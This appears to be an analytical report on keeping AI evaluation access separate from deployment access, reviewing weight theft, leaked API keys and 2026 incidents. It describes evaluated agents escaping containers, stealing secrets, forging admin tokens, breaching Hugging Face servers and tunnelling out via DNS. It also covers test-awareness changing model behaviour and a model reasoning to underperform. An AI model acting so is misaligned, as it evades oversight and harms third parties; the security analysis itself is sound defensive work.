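The variant's results are difficult to apply to the released model. Anthropic's helpful-only version of Mythos 5 came from an earlier snapshot than the final model and had its refusals trained away. Anthropic used it for expert red-teaming, for trials of how much the model helps people plan an attack, and for automated tests about known biological weapons. Anthropic says in a footnote that it did not directly compare the two models' performance, but expects their risk-relevant capabilities to be broadly similar. That is plausible, but some of the evidence on biological risk depends on it. Anthropic used the final model for the automated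 tests about novel weapons, where refusals were not a problem, so those results do not depend on the two models being similar.

Training the model not to refuse also did not eliminate refusals completely. Anthropic had another model grade 2,440 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests for signs of refusal or deliberate underperformance, and a researcher read the nine with raised scores. In two of them, the helpful-only model reasoned that it should not try too hard to evade DNA-order screening. In six, it considered refusing and then did the task. Anthropic thinks this hardly affected its conclusions. A separate audit, with about 1,450 investigations of each of the two versions, found few significant differences in misbehaviour that the models started on their own. This supports applying findings about one version's conduct to the other, but it does not show whether the two are equally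 capable.

### Copied weights

Revoking a key does not affect a weight file that somebody has already stolen. The thief can run it on other machines, without classifiers or monitoring, and has no reason to contact the developer again.

A developer that holds the only copies of a model can withdraw it from everyone. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and later restored access, according to notices on its announcement page. A stolen copy would have kept working during the suspension. Anthropic also keeps records of all traffic to the two models for 30 days, which gives it some chance of tracing the misuse of a key, but use of stolen weights would not appear in those records.

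Because Fable and Mythos have identical weights, someone who stole Fable's weights would also have Mythos's. The stolen file would not include the classifiers that distinguish the two products, so the trained refusals would be the only safeguard left to remove. In the June system card, Anthropic says a highly sophisticated state attacker making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic does not think such attackers are currently prioritizing this.

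Someone with a stolen key can also copy a model's capabilities gradually, by collecting its outputs and using them to train another model. Cancelling the key does not retrieve the outputs they have already collected. This is probably slower and less complete than copying the weights, but it is still a reason to limit how much a single key can request, as well as how long it works.

Each additional set of servers stores another copy of the weights. If ten storage sites each had an independent 1 per cent chance of a theft in a given year, the chance of losing at least one copy would be 9.6 per cent. Real sites are not independent, because they often share administrators, login systems and software. An attacker who gets into one may already have what is needed to enter the others. An eleventh site then adds less risk than it would if the sites were independent, but only because the first ten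 were already less secure than they looked.

Encryption only partly protects the weights. A developer can encrypt the copy at each site with a different key, so that a thief who obtains one site's key cannot decrypt files taken from another. But every copy contains the same weights, so a thief who decrypts one does not need the others. Each server also has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an attacker who controls the server may be able to read them then. Some chips reduce this risk by keeping memory encrypted while they work.

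Changing the encryption keys therefore helps only before someone has decrypted a copy. If an attacker has taken a key but no file, re-encrypting the files under new keys makes the stolen key useless. A developer can also make an encrypted copy unreadable by destroying its key, which is easier than finding and erasing every backup.

The developer still has to know where all its copies are. In July 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI had to contain a family of research models that it had never meant to release. By its later account, staff shut down all reported workloads and locked down the weights by 23 July, then found another little-used checkpoint of the same family and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. Finding the last checkpoint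 it mentions took six more days, even though all these copies were on systems that OpenAI controlled. OpenAI could not have deleted copies that had left those systems.

### How much the configuration changes behaviour

OpenAI's August report on the incident compares a model's behavior under test and production settings. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how readily a model attacks infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must develop working exploits for software vulnerabilities. OpenAI found that this tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the harness and system prompt from one of its products.

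A fall of that size from changing instructions and software would be impressive, but the figure is hard to interpret. OpenAI reports it twice, once for the harness of ChatGPT, its general chatbot, and once for the harness of Codex, its coding agent, where it calls the experiments preliminary. The sizes agree, since the Codex result is below 1 per cent of the baseline. These could be two experiments or one experiment labelled inconsistently. OpenAI says both times that the tendency "can" fall this far, which may describe the best result rather than a typical one.

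OpenAI gives no sample sizes or baseline rate for the comparison, and both matter for a claim about rare events. If a model attacked outside infrastructure in 20 per cent of runs under test settings, a 100-fold fall would bring the rate to 0.2 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was no higher than 0.2 per cent, the testers would need about 1,500 runs without a single attack. If the baseline was 2 per cent, they would need about 15,000. OpenAI may have done that many runs, but a smaller experiment could also have produced the 100-fold figure.

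The comparison changes the harness and the system prompt together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The baseline used the shorter, more generic prompts that OpenAI gives research models in evaluations, while the Codex prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. Some of the improvement may come from those instructions.

Production differs from these evaluations in other ways too. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents in the incident ran without classifiers and with reduced safeguards, and some could use much more reasoning than OpenAI's products allow. OpenAI says it configured the agents differently from the commercial version but does not say whether the weights were identical. For Codex, OpenAI recommends a mode in which a second model reviews risky tool calls before they run. In preliminary experiments on recorded runs from the incident, this reviewer would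 have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested.

The comparison measures how a model behaves under given settings, not how well access controls keep callers from reaching it. It does show what a caller might lose or gain by using the wrong configuration. If the figure holds up, a company that mistakenly ran its agents on the evaluation settings would be using a much less restrained model, even if nobody there intended any harm.

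Smaller differences of the same kind exist within ordinary deployment. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. Anthropic reports a similar benefit from the website's prompt for Mythos 5.1. A test in one setting can therefore overstate or understate how carefully the model behaves in the other.

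### Whether separation reveals the test

A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being evaluated, but separate systems for evaluation and deployment need not reveal this. A language model works on the text it receives, which includes the system prompt, user messages, tool descriptions and tool outputs. The gateway uses the key and the hostname before that text reaches the model, so a developer can keep both out of the text. The model also cannot see classifiers that run beside it, at least until one interrupts.

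An agent with a command line can find out more by looking up its machine's name and listing its settings. A hostname containing the word "eval" or a key left in those settings becomes part of the text it reads. The developer can avoid this by giving the test machine a neutral name and keeping credentials in the gateway. The prompt and the tools are harder to disguise because the model needs them to do the task.

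Recent models pick up such cues well. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined a pre-release checkpoint of Mythos 5 and shared its findings with Anthropic. When asked to tell real deployment transcripts from artificial reproductions of them, the model was right 84 per cent of the time in one comparison, against 78 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 50 per cent for guessing. In AISI's main evaluation, Mythos 5 never mentioned that it might be in a test unless someone asked. AISI attributes this mainly to new methods for making its tests realistic, but warns that a model may notice a test without mentioning it.

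Those methods relied on non-public API access, which let AISI see the probabilities the model gave to certain pieces of text. AISI needed this more sensitive access to make the test look more like ordinary use.

Matching the production harness helps only a little by itself. Anthropic's researchers took prompts from training exercises, rewrote the user's message to be more realistic and added parts of a deployment harness. Signs in the model's internal activity that it expected a grader to score its work became only modestly less frequent. The researchers tested a somewhat different version of Mythos 5, so the result may not apply exactly to the released one, but the task itself evidently still contains cues that it is a test. Anthropic also found that test scenarios built from real coding sessions aroused less suspicion than invented ones, although on two of its three measures they still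 aroused more than real use did.

A model's beliefs about its situation can change its behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning text of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. In a similar experiment, Anthropic suppressed three patterns inside Mythos 5 that it associates with awareness of testing. Suppressing one of them clearly increased misbehaviour, but suppressing unrelated patterns sometimes had an effect of comparable size, so this evidence is weaker.

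The o3 result suggests that a test can make a model look better than it is. In OpenAI's comparison, however, the model behaved worse under test settings than under production settings. The two results are compatible if the safety instructions in the production prompt mattered more than any hint about testing, or if a model given an ExploitGym task treats it as an exercise under either prompt. OpenAI's figures do not show which explanation is right.

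To learn how its product will behave, a developer can use the production prompt, tools and reasoning limits in the evaluation environment while keeping the keys and networks separate. Capability tests still need reduced safeguards, and Apollo Research says some tests of behaviour do too, because safety training may suppress a dangerous tendency without removing it. Apollo suggests that the most sensitive work could take place in isolated environments.

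## Cases in which people got through with the wrong access

In five incidents that came to light in 2026, outsiders obtained, or nearly obtained, access they were not meant to have. One incident was at Anthropic, two were at METR, and there was one each at Comet and Braintrust, which sell software for evaluating AI models. Only the Anthropic incident reportedly ended with outsiders using a restricted frontier model, and most public information about it comes from one anonymous source.

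### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, on 7 April 2026. It withheld the model from general release because the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentions about 40 further organisations with access. They were to use the model for defence before attackers had anything comparable.

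Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documentation it had seen. According to The Next Web, the group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration. This makes it fairly likely that they had access to something, but outsiders can't check what the demonstration showed.

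According to the source, the credential was for evaluation work. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, a discussion page that quotes the Bloomberg story at length, says the source worked for an Anthropic contractor and had permission to use Anthropic models and software related to evaluating them. The permission came through a company for which the source had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models. Landymore's *Rogue Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Dangerous New Mythos AI* describes the permission in the same way, but it relies on the same Bloomberg report and so is not independent confirmation.

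"Evaluating" could mean that contractors test a model for dangerous abilities, or that they rate its answers so that the developer can train it further. Bloomberg did not name the company, and Anthropic told CBS News only that it works with a small number of vendors to develop its models (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). The case may therefore involve a rater's login rather than the kind of access that METR or SecureBio has.

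Anthropic confirmed much less than the group claimed.

| | What the group told Bloomberg | What Anthropic said |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | A handful of people had used it regularly since the day of the announcement | It was investigating a report of unauthorised access |
| Route | A contractor's permission, together with a guess at the model's online location | The report concerned one of its third-party vendor environments |
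| Extent | The group could also use many other unreleased Anthropic models | It had no evidence of access beyond the vendor environment or of any effect on its own systems |

The two accounts of how far the access went don't necessarily conflict. A vendor that evaluates models for Anthropic might well have several unreleased ones in its own environment, and someone could use them all without accessing Anthropic's internal systems. Landymore reports a stronger statement, that Anthropic had found no evidence of unauthorised access to Mythos at all, but CBS News and The Next Web both give the narrower version.

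The group says it guessed the model's location from the format Anthropic had used for other models. If that is right, keeping the address secret gave no protection. Some details of the format had come out in a data breach at Mercor, a startup that works on AI training with several developers. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces that breach to a compromise of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects software to AI models. The LiteLLM compromise therefore seems to have helped the group find Anthropic's model.

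The Next Web attributes the access to the guess. A guess alone would have been enough only if the server accepted anyone who found it, and Bloomberg described the contractor's permission as crucial. Some check must therefore have accepted a credential that should not have worked for this model. Anthropic may have given the contractor permission for all unreleased models, so that Mythos Preview became available when it was added to that group. This would fit the claim about the other unreleased models. Or the server may have checked that the credential was valid but not which models it covered. The vendor may also have held a broader credential that its workers shared, in which case their requests would have looked to Anthropic like those of an approved vendor.

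The public evidence does not show which of these happened, and the fixes differ. Anthropic could correct an overbroad permission or a missing check on its own servers, but it would need the vendor's help to stop workers from sharing a credential.

Anthropic said the group did not get beyond the vendor's environment. This is weak evidence, because the company said it within a day or so of the first report, when it had only begun to investigate. The group said that, to avoid detection, it had run no prompts about cybersecurity and had kept to tasks such as building simple websites. Monitoring for harmful requests would have found nothing. Monitoring who was calling the model might have caught them, but the group apparently still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

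Anthropic seems to have learned of the access from Bloomberg, since it said it was investigating a report, though it may have noticed earlier without saying so. It does not appear to have published any findings since, so nobody outside the company can say what it changed.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the view of David Lindner, the head of information security at Contrast Security, that the leak was bound to happen. He argues that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access and that each additional person made a leak more likely. He is probably right about large groups, but the reported route did not go through a partner, so a shorter list of partners would not have kept out a contractor whose permission came from evaluation work. Lindner also concludes that China must already have the model if a random forum could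 get it. That goes too far on this evidence, because the forum had help from someone with a working permission. A state could recruit such a person too, but this case does not show that any state did.

A much weaker report concerns access in the other direction, from a customer's account to unreleased models. Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* claims that GPT-5.5 and other unreleased OpenAI models briefly appeared in Codex for some paying users when an internal menu went live by accident. Even if that is accurate, those users may not have been able to use the models, because a gateway that refuses by default would reject the requests even with the models listed in the menu.

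### METR's stolen key, March 2026

In March 2026, a thief stole an API key from METR that belonged to the organisation's account for public models. A researcher with no access to sensitive models or data had put the key on a personal server, rented from Amazon, to run agents. The researcher had deliberately made the server reachable from the internet, but behind a Google login.

With the key, the thief could call models that anyone can buy access to, and used about $600,000 worth over three weeks. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so, as Infosecurity Magazine points out, the figure is the commercial value of the usage and not a loss to METR.

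The login failed first. The researcher had "vibe-coded" the application on the server, meaning an AI wrote most of the code, and a fault in it silently switched the login off, which engineers call failing open. The application would still have worked normally for the researcher, with nothing to reveal the fault.

The agents on the server could also read the key, so a stranger who could give them instructions could get it from them. METR's proxy is meant to prevent this, but it did not cover the personal server. The server was open to the internet for several days, while the illicit use went on for three weeks. Closing the server would not have disabled the stolen key.

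Access limits protected METR's sensitive models, because neither the key nor the credentials of the researcher who had it gave access to them. METR searched for any compromise beyond the single key and found none. Calif, its security consultant, validated the findings and carried out its own assessment.

METR had deliberately kept its public-model account separate from its sensitive ones, and that worked. But it was luck that the researcher who made the mistake had no sensitive access. A colleague on a confidential evaluation would probably have had only a proxy token, which is of little use without the VPN, though METR also holds keys that give direct access to sensitive models. METR counts the incident as a near miss. It has since clarified its rules about putting METR credentials on machines it does not control, which suggests the rules were not clear enough in March.

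METR itself noticed the theft, but only after realizing that the large increase in usage was not part of an evaluation. It gives several reasons for the delay. Its normal work uses very large numbers of tokens (the word fragments by which providers measure usage), and tests of pre-release models produce so many spurious error messages that staff had got used to them. METR's usage dashboard did not show all users when a provider was refusing requests for exceeding its rate limit. And because the credits were free, the extra usage did not generate a bill or exhaust a budget.

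The developer could also see the traffic, but METR says it alerted the developer and mentions no warning from them. An evaluator's ordinary use may also look like theft to the provider.

The theft of a more dangerous key could go unnoticed under the same conditions. A thief who wants free computing has to use a lot of it, and the heavy use eventually exposed this one. Someone who wanted a few answers from a helpful-only model might need only a few hundred requests, which would be hard to notice among an evaluator's normal traffic.

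When METR found the server, it revoked all of the researcher's access, copied the server for investigation, replaced every credential on it and wiped the researcher's laptop. It now requires a security review before a researcher puts an application on the public internet. It has also extended its monitoring, reduced false alarms and added spending alerts where it can.

### METR's query tool, May 2026

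In early May, somebody warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to be after money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. METR saw them scanning its new services, testing login details against its sign-in providers, trying to get access tokens and sending deceptive messages to staff. They used AI agents heavily to search for weaknesses.

During the same weeks, METR had a separate problem with its public website, where anyone can read transcripts of its evaluations. The site accidentally exposed a tool for querying a database. The tool was read-only, and by default it returned only what METR had already published. It required no credential because the data it was meant to return was public.

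Because of a bug, people could bypass the default and read unpublished results. These should have concerned only public models, so exposing them would have been embarrassing but not dangerous. But METR had accidentally loaded some outputs from its sensitive category into the same database.

Three faults therefore had to coincide to put sensitive outputs at risk. If METR had not exposed the tool, outsiders could not have exploited the bug. Without the bug, the tool would have returned only public data. If METR had put the outputs in the right database, an intruder could have read unpublished results but not sensitive ones. METR's information barriers may have worked perfectly where the sensitive data was supposed to be, but they could not protect a copy stored elsewhere.

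The hackers probed the tool in passing before METR knew about the campaign. METR found no indication that they discovered the bug or obtained any non-public data. It considers it highly unlikely that they got the sensitive transcripts, because they would have had to find and exploit the bug, work out which transcripts were sensitive, and download them without causing any error messages. This judgement is reasonable, but it depends on what METR's logs recorded, and METR has since increased its logging of database queries.

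No layer of security clearly held by design in this case. METR took the tool offline during its first response to the hackers, then put it back online a few days later without noticing the bug. The hackers did not try the tool again. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR shut the tool down and paid a reward. Both warnings in May, about the hackers and about the bug, came from outside METR.

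METR responded to the tip by immediately switching off nearly all its public services and its own staff's access to sensitive data until it knew how far the attack had gone. It now runs its public applications in an isolated environment, so that a wrong setting in one of them cannot expose internal data. It has also hired a head of security, shut down infrastructure it no longer needed, and paid Calif for further simulated attacks.

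The May incident shows that an organisation can separate its access keys well but fail to separate the outputs obtained with them. Nobody gained the use of a model, and an intruder could have read the existing transcripts but not generated new ones.

### Why grading software collects keys

Companies that build products on AI models need to know whether the models behave as intended. A shop, for example, might want to check that its support assistant follows the refund policy. Reading thousands of conversations is slow, so the shop can use evaluation software that sends each of the assistant's answers to a second model for grading, then collects and displays the scores.

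The software needs an API key for the grading model. If it also has a page where staff can compare several models' responses to the same prompt, it needs a key from each provider. It has to store these keys because grading continues when nobody is there to type them in.

A stored key is harder to protect than a stored password. A website only has to check a password, so it can keep a scrambled version that is useless to a thief. Evaluation software has to send the whole key to the provider with every request, so it must be able to recover the original. The settings page may show only asterisks after the user saves the key, but the program behind the page can still use it.

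When the vendor hosts the software, it can hold all its customers' keys in one place. If 500 customers each connect three providers, the vendor holds 1,500 keys. An intruder who wants to use AI models at other people's expense would do better to attack that store than the customers one at a time.

Most of these keys presumably give access to public models, because most customers are testing ordinary products. The separation of evaluation and deployment access is at risk when a customer connects a restricted model to the same tool. Who can reach that model then depends on the vendor's security, even though the developer may never have heard of the vendor.

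### Comet, October 2026

Comet makes an open-source evaluation platform called Opik and also runs it as an online service. *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) gives a detailed account of Comet's disclosure. Brinsa runs a firm that advises companies on AI risk, so he has some interest in making the subject seem urgent, but he is careful about what Comet has and hasn't explained.

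Between 24 and 26 October, an intruder used an API key from an inactive account on Comet's website. Every Opik user has this kind of key for working with their own projects. Comet says it has no evidence that the key leaked from its own systems. The account had no administrator rights and no access to customers' workspaces, but it was still a member of a few workspaces that Comet used for internal tests. From those workspaces, the intruder obtained 29 of Comet's own keys for OpenAI and Anthropic models.

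Comet had failed to remove an unused account, which OWASP's list calls improper offboarding. By itself, this would have exposed only some test projects. The more serious fault was in the settings where Opik stores keys for AI providers. Comet has not described exactly how the intruder extracted the keys, but the fix suggests that someone who could edit the settings could have a saved key sent to an address the key's owner had never approved. Opik now makes users re-enter the key whenever they change the provider's address, and it restricts which addresses it will send requests to.

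The lack of administrator rights was therefore less of a limit than it sounds, because the attack depended on permission to edit the provider settings. Brinsa notes that Comet does not say whether the inactive account had that permission or whether the intruder used other accounts created during the attack.

Comet says that the barrier around customers' workspaces held and that the intruder did not reach any customer's data, account or provider keys, based on access logs that include those of every account the intruder created. The intruder also tried to use the same flaw against other Comet systems.

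An AI provider noticed unusual activity and told Comet. This is the main difference from METR's experience in March, when a large theft continued for three weeks. Comet's case shows that a provider can sometimes recognise misuse of an evaluation company's keys before the company does.

Comet revoked the keys, removed the inactive account from every workspace and searched all workspaces for other members who should have been removed. It also replaced its internal credentials and began monitoring for unusual outgoing traffic and changes to provider settings. Comet fixed Opik's code on 26 October, the last day of the intrusion.

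Organisations that run Opik on their own servers were not part of this incident, but earlier open-source versions had the same flaw. The standard installations come with the login switched off and treat anyone who can reach the software as a fully authorised user. Upgrading adds the rule about re-entering the key, but the restriction on addresses is loose by default, and the operator has to tighten it. Brinsa concludes that the network boundary is then the only authentication. That may be acceptable for an ordinary company, but an evaluator that runs agents inside the same network would give them access to whatever keys the software holds.

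Brinsa also warns against using one key for both evaluation and a live product. If the evaluation tool leaks the key, the customer has to choose between leaving it active and interrupting the product. A separate key for the tool avoids that choice.

### Braintrust, May 2026

In May, attackers got into an Amazon Web Services account used by the internal systems of Braintrust, which sells software for evaluating and monitoring AI applications. According to SecurityWeek, Braintrust believes the attackers probably gained access through the account to the keys that customers' organisations use to call AI models.

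The account had the legitimate purpose of letting Braintrust's software do its work. Whatever check protected it failed, and the attackers probably found credentials belonging to many companies inside. At Comet, by contrast, the 29 keys belonged to the company itself, and the intruder could not reach its customers' keys.

Braintrust found suspicious activity on 4 May. Paganini (2026) reports in *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* that the company immediately locked the account, restricted access to related systems and replaced its internal credentials. Paubox's *Braintrust tells customers to rotate API keys after AWS account breach* adds that it brought in outside specialists to investigate. Braintrust says these steps contained the intrusion. However, they could not cancel keys that the attackers might already have copied.

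After the intrusion, Braintrust recommended that every customer replace any organisation-wide AI provider key it had used on the service. Only the customers or their providers could do this. Braintrust also sent customers signs of the intrusion to look for. Some customers will have replaced their keys within the hour, but others may not have read the message for days.

Braintrust said at least one customer had been affected, and SecurityWeek reports that three others had seen suspicious spikes in their use of AI providers. The spikes could have other causes, but the true number may also be higher, because customers who don't check their usage can't report a spike.

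Langfuse, another evaluation platform, has also had trouble with stored keys, as Comet and Braintrust did. Its *Responsible Disclosure* lists security flaws reported by outside researchers, including one that let ordinary members of a project retrieve its stored provider keys. Members were supposed to be able to use the models without seeing the keys. The list doesn't show that anyone exploited the flaw, but it makes the Comet flaw look less specific to one product.

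### What incident reports can establish

A detailed report of a single failure can show that a control is insufficient, however many attempts the control has stopped. Reports can also reveal combinations of faults that a designer might not think of, such as METR's exposed tool, faulty restriction and misplaced data.

These cases are less useful for showing that a control works. METR's public-model key gave no access to sensitive models, as METR intended, but METR does not say whether the thief tried to reach any. The thief may have wanted only cheap computing, and so may the hackers who left METR's query tool alone. In a report, a control that nobody attacked may look the same as one that resisted an attack.

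None of the five cases is a confirmed example of the most dangerous pairing, in which an ordinary customer's key gives access to a model without its safeguards. This might mean that developers guard their evaluation endpoints well, that nobody has noticed a failure, or that a company noticed one and did not disclose it. The Mythos Preview case comes closest to a confirmed example of the opposite, in which someone uses evaluation access to reach a restricted deployment, but it depends on a report that Anthropic has not verified.

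Case reports cannot show how often controls fail, because nobody knows what share of incidents becomes public. These five would imply about six incidents in all if nine in ten become public, but about fifty if only one in ten does. The public incidents are also unlikely to be typical. Heavy use of stolen keys shows up in usage figures, while light use of a dangerous model may not. The Mythos group tried to look harmless, and the public knows about it because somebody talked to a reporter. METR published its two incidents although it believes nobody obtained sensitive information, which many organisations would not have done.

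Even with a true count of incidents, calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many credentials were in use, how long each was valid and how often someone tried to misuse them. Attempts are the easiest of these to observe. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* describes how Amazon used decoy servers to record attackers whose AI agents were searching for model keys in software exposed to the internet. The decoys show that people are looking for such keys, but not how often they succeed against real systems, because a decoy is set up to be attacked and contains no real keys.

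## Cases in which models under evaluation reached other systems

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing reached part of the company's cloud infrastructure and the live systems of Hugging Face, where developers share models and datasets. Unlike the intruders at METR and Comet, who needed a way in from outside, the agents started inside OpenAI's evaluation environment with a working credential that OpenAI had given them.

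### A service that every test could reach

OpenAI was running ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Each run had its own container, a closed-off software environment that shares a machine with others. The containers had no direct internet connection.

Programming tasks often need extra software packages, so OpenAI let the containers call an internal package service, which downloaded packages from the internet and kept copies. According to OpenAI's August technical report, many research workloads by design used the same credential for this service.

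The shared package service let agents in otherwise isolated runs communicate. On 12 May, an agent in a training run could not get a file it needed, so it left a note in the service asking other agents for it. Agents in other runs found such notes and added their own, until the service worked as a message board. The shared credential already gave them the access they needed to do this.

By 26 May, agents had also found a way to make the service send requests to the internet for them, which gave the containers an unintended indirect connection.

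Separate credentials would have let OpenAI tell the runs apart in the service's records. If each credential had also given access only to its own run's files, the notes could not have spread so easily. But neither measure would have closed the indirect route to the internet, because that route depended on what the service itself could reach.

### From the first alert to containment

On 26 June, agents combined the shared credential with a flaw in the package service and gained administrator rights over it. OpenAI's monitoring raised its first alert on 27 June, about scanning inside the research environment. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that the run was using the package service as a message board and as a way through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

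Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team at OpenAI had already seen, a month earlier, an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled the next alert did not understand what the message board meant.

That alert came on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. Over 5 and 6 July, staff also removed the shared credential from new research workloads and blocked the route that had led to administrator rights. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were on the internet again.

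Removing the shared credential did not prevent the intrusion at Hugging Face. The rebuilt service still accepted some requests from callers with no credential, and on 9 July it issued anonymous callers access tokens valid for a year. The agents also found new flaws in it. OpenAI had fixed the fault it knew about but still let every test call a service with internet access.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working credentials of Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. Agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run their own code on 41 of its production servers. Starting from one server, they gained administrator-level access in several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

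They collected more credentials on the way, including one for Hugging Face's VPN. They used it to connect an outside machine to the company's private network and get past the network barrier around its source code. The barrier let in any machine with a valid VPN credential, whether or not it was an employee's.

Narrow permissions limited the damage from one set of credentials but did not end the attack. A GPT-5.6 agent obtained temporary credentials for a single production server and could read information about that server, but Hugging Face's systems denied its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. Agents that had gained broader access elsewhere did obtain such secrets.

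OpenAI began its main response after another alert on 19 July, this time about unusual requests to its identity systems. On 20 July it connected the activity to the intrusion that Hugging Face had made public four days earlier and started containment.

### Keys to OpenAI's own cloud

The 19 July activity was separate from the attack on Hugging Face, but it shows more about credentials. Agents escaped a container belonging to the package service and took control of the machine running it, then of the cluster of machines it belonged to. There they obtained tokens for OpenAI's secrets management service, which supplies software with passwords and keys. They also obtained tokens for the cloud identity service, which determines what each account may do, and for a system that builds and tests software automatically.

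They used credentials from that cluster to read 956 stored secrets. Some were for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and an intruder could use those secrets to try to interfere with detection.

This was a worse credential failure than the shared package login, which OpenAI had given the agents so that they could install software. Nobody had meant them to have the cloud tokens, but machines supporting untrusted agents held credentials for central services, so an agent that controlled those machines could reach far more than packages. Separate keys for evaluation would have helped little if evaluation machines could fetch other keys from the secrets store.

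In another run on the same day, agents using a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package service, including the service's encrypted signing key and what they needed to decrypt it. With the key, the agents could sign their own administrator tokens, which the service would accept as valid. Responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that models had created, but deleting accounts is not enough in such a case, because anyone with the key can sign new tokens until the operator replaces it.

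OpenAI states that none of this affected customer data or the functioning and availability of its products. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, while METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined how the models behaved. OpenAI's statement is consistent with good separation between the research environment and the systems that serve customers, but it is not strong evidence of it, because agents looking for answers to ExploitGym had little reason to go after customer data. OpenAI also names only a few of the 956 secrets, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the others would have given access to a production system.

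### What OpenAI changed

From 20 July, OpenAI at first blocked all outbound network access for workloads in the affected research environment. It also required each workload to run in a small virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer and is generally harder to escape than a container. It blocked access to the package service and later removed the service from that environment. In a July update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted researchers' access to it. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and models derived from it.

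The same public statement, from 21 July, described the test environment as "highly isolated". By August, OpenAI had accepted that blocking direct internet access is not enough when a workload can reach and exploit shared services. Its plan for the research infrastructure restricts outbound traffic to approved destinations and bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, even indirectly. If a task requires web content, those workloads can use only a service that supplies stored content.

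Gateways and separate firewalls enforce these rules, and further controls are meant to stop a workload from changing its own network boundary. On 19 July, agents used stolen credentials to create public entry points in OpenAI's cloud, which may have opened a small part of its internal infrastructure to internet traffic.

The plan also requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two layers of network restrictions, one at the sandbox (the isolated environment) and one at the cluster. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that those machines can still call. It lists all these measures under "Changes made" but describes several as still in progress.

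The plan has much less on credentials. OpenAI calls its first group of measures "network and access protections", but all four concern network traffic or detecting attempts to get around the limits. None gives each run its own credential, shortens the life of tokens or reduces what a test machine can fetch from the secrets store. In its post of 18 August, OpenAI also said it had removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that stay in force whether or not anyone needs them, but it did not specify which ones. OpenAI may have made more changes to its credentials than it has published, but the July failures would justify a more detailed account.

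### September's escape and the offline policy

On 20 September, another research model found an indirect way out of its environment, this time during training. Its task was to identify the author of a blog post from clues, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). After the search tool returned nothing useful, the agent discovered that the environment's name service, which translates website names into network addresses, was passing queries outside the environment. It used this to put questions to a public chatbot.

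OpenAI's monitoring detected the activity within 15 minutes, and a person soon began reviewing it. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then added blocks at two independent layers and limited the name service to approved sites and types of query. The agent apparently needed no credential for any of this, so the only error was in how the run was isolated.

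OpenAI paused frontier training after the escape. Training resumed on 1 October, according to the company's statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). On 23 October OpenAI announced that frontier models would train without live internet access, and Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the policy also covers most evaluation. Agents still have browsers and other tools, but use them on a stored copy of part of the web.

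OpenAI kept some outside connections after July for metrics, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. When OpenAI had its own agents attack the environment, they gained limited internet access through weaknesses in almost every one of these services. OpenAI says it has patched the software and tightened the network further, but according to Diario TI, outside evaluators have not verified all the fixes.

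Authentication is probably the hardest of these services to remove, because the separation depends on it. An environment that checks credentials has to contact the system that stores the credential records, or at least hold the keys for checking signatures. A developer can give the evaluation environment its own login service, but the agents still have to be able to call it.

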